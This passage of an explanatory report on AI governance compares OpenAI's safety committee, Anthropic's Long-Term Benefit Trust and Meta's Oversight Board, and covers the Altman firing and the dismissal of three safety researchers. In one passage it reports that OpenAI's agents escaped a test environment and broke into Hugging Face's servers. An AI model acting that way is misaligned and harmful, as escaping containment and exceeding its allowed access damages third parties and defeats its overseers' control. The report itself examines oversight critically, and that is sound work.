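The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

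The campaign also doubts that the committee is independent enough. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so the same people represented both the foundation and the company on almost every question. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Two newer directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

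In September the foundation appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director, and he also joined the committee. He is the second foundation director who only observes the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment is some evidence that the foundation will accept a critic. Christiano also advises CAISI, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he will stay out of all of CAISI's model evaluations and its work on OpenAI. This deals with the direct conflict of interest, but it may not reassure people who already suspect that testers and developers are too close.

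### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced it in 2023, explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. That number was to grow to a majority within four years. The trustees also receive notice of actions that could significantly change the company. The description mentions no power to block a model, so a trustee who thought one was dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. A Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz describes the trust as more powerful and able to stop company decisions (Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026)).

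Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the current trustees now select new ones in consultation with the company. None has a financial stake in Anthropic. The newest trustee, added in October 2026, is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

A majority of seats doesn't always give the trust a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty in early October, which left three directors on each side. Anthropic's chief executive, whom the trust doesn't elect, breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others until someone filled the seat.

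A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how large that majority has to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the agreement. The designers don't mention any such right for the public, whose interests the trust exists to protect.

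Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has renewed these doubts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company owned by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. The trust will still elect its own directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust. Experts also told the Associated Press that the structure leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

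### An older model from social media

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts on its platforms. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board's charter in 2019. According to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019), the charter provided for up to 40 part-time members and a trust to pay and oversee them, with initial funding from the company.

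Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, and together they chose the other early members. Since then, a committee of the board has selected new members and the trustees have formally appointed them, under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023). The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about a post. During a public consultation on the charter, people worried that the company would keep the power to remove members, and Facebook (2019) confirmed that the trust would hold that power.

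Meta says the Oversight Board's rulings on posts are binding unless carrying them out would break the law, while its wider policy recommendations are only advice. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the board's panels generally have to follow earlier decisions, which supports neutrality by making rulings more consistent. The board publishes the trust agreement meant to protect it from Meta in *How We Are Governed*. Anthropic could do the same for its trust with little downside.

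The table compares the three bodies.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks members | The foundation's board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | A committee of the board, with formal appointment by trustees |
| What it can block | Any model release | No direct power over releases in Anthropic's 2023 description | Meta's decisions on particular posts |
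| What the public can see | The agreement with California and a yearly company report | Trustees' names, but not the trust agreement | Rulings, charter and trust agreement |
| Who can remove members | The foundation's board | The other trustees, by not re-electing them after a year | Trustees, for misconduct only |

Meta's Oversight Board is the most open of the three, but its rulings also cost the company the least to obey. A single post rarely affects Meta's profits much, and Meta can restore it if the board finds that removing it was a mistake. Halting a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Meta's acceptance of rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would accept a ruling against a major release.

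### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Within five days, Altman and the board had agreed that he would return. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him stayed on the board.

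Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

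The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but almost no OpenAI employees accepted the decision. The directors had given staff very little explanation, and the experiments on giving reasons suggest that this hurt the board. But many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the dismissal put at risk. A fuller explanation might not have changed their minds, and they may have been right to think the decision was a mistake.

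The foundation can still replace the company's directors. If it did so against the wishes of most employees, they could again threaten to leave. Once a crisis begins, a board may have only a few days to win staff over, so it needs some legitimacy among them beforehand.

### Three dismissed safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation.

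OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

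The researchers dispute this. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with the evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. Jasmine Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, had reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

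Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the safety and security committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, including safety staff. But a part-time committee depends on employees to tell it what is going wrong. If they stop raising concerns because they can't tell what the company will punish, the committee loses information even if all three dismissals were justified. Someone both sides trust could read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, as a judge or a panel with security clearance might do for a government tester.

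### Experts, juries, contractors and algorithms

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 93 US Facebook users judged four kinds of moderator: an expert panel, a jury of users, a paid contractor and an algorithm. Each participant saw four real posts on divisive subjects, each with a made-up decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers randomly varied the decision and who had supposedly made it. Participants then answered five questions about matters such as whether the moderator was fair and should have the authority to decide, giving a total score from 5 to 25.

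In a study by Pan and colleagues, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. They also scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, but that gap could be due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to do best, because juries are independent and represent users.

Participants also named the most trustworthy and most impartial of the four. Some gave more than one answer.

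| | Most trustworthy | Most impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 28% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 18% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% |

Many people thought the algorithm was impartial but did not trust it to make good decisions. An oversight body that seems neutral may likewise need to show that it is competent.

Whether people agreed with the decision mattered much more than who made it. Those who agreed most gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who disagreed most, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. There was no clear sign that people minded an unwelcome decision less when experts had made it. One of the five questions asked how satisfied people were with the handling of the decision, so the total score partly reflects agreement, but analyzing each question separately gave consistent results.

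Few participants seemed to think about independence. Among those who considered the expert panel the most impartial, only 8% gave independence as a reason. Half of those who considered the panel the most trustworthy mentioned its training and knowledge. A company might therefore gain some legitimacy by appointing qualified people, even if it chooses them itself. But participants read only short descriptions, and Pan and colleagues did not vary who appointed the experts. Independence could matter much more to people who had read in the news that a panel member owned shares in the company.

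The sample was also small, and its members were better educated than the US population. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. It asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. Respondents again saw experts as more legitimate than ordinary people or an algorithm. Juries of ordinary people gained legitimacy if they were larger, politically balanced, required to know something about the news and able to discuss the content. Respondents saw the best version as about as legitimate as an expert panel. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did but still preferred them to a basic jury.

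Both experiments fit Feinstein's finding that expertise makes an agency's decisions seem more legitimate. They also suggest that a company could make a public panel more acceptable by requiring some knowledge and giving members time to deliberate. But who decides may matter more for AI safety, because people can't judge a model's safety for themselves the way they can judge a post by reading it.

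### When companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a written set of principles for training a model. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

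Anthropic trained a research model on the public's rules. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The published evaluation covered only the model's behaviour and did not measure whether the project made people trust Anthropic more.

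In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The teams tried methods such as video discussions and online voting with participants in several countries. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. It later set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

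OpenAI reported that participants in many of the funded projects became more hopeful about the public's ability to help guide AI. That hope is different from trusting OpenAI or believing it has the right to decide. The projects also had no comparison group of non-participants, so they can't show whether people who only heard about them would have reacted the same way.

Both companies mainly asked how a chatbot should behave. People might have cared more about whether to build a more powerful model, or what level of danger should stop a release. Those questions are also riskier to ask, because rejecting the public's advice on a profitable release could backfire, as ignoring a mini-public did in the Flemish experiment.

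### Can a company oversee itself?

Critics argue that oversight can never look neutral when it was designed by the company it oversees. The company writes the rules, picks the first members and usually keeps some way to change the arrangement. Money can also divide an oversight body's loyalties. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees avoid this particular conflict because they have no financial stake.

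Even an honest body would struggle to prove its independence. If it never objects to a release, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe or the body is weak. If it objects privately, as OpenAI's committee did, the public gives it no credit.

Still, "never" is too strong. Government testers such as CAISI have divided loyalties too, and a company can give up some control in ways outsiders can check, as Meta did when it left the removal of board members to a trust. California's agreement with OpenAI goes further because the state can take a dispute to court.

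Defenders of company oversight reply that it can act sooner and see more. Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI was advancing faster than the laws that might restrain it. An internal committee doesn't have to wait for a new law or a public consultation. Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI's company board and receives the same information as its directors, whereas an outside tester sees only what the developer agrees to share. The committee can therefore question a model's safety while there is still time to change the model.

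But access helps only if someone has the time and skill to use it. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether OpenAI's committee knew about the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. Company oversight also restrains only one developer at a time. If Anthropic's directors held back a model, customers could buy a similar one from a competitor. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

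The critics and defenders can both be right about the same committee, because the critics are mostly describing perceived legitimacy and the defenders are describing how well a body can do its job. Outside checks can help by giving people something to rely on besides the company's word. Some AI companies have let independent evaluators examine their internal safeguards and publish findings, although critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) want evaluators to have wider access. Christiano, now an insider, takes a similar view, writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's committee could start by publishing a list of the releases it has delayed, with its reasons for each once they are safe to disclose.
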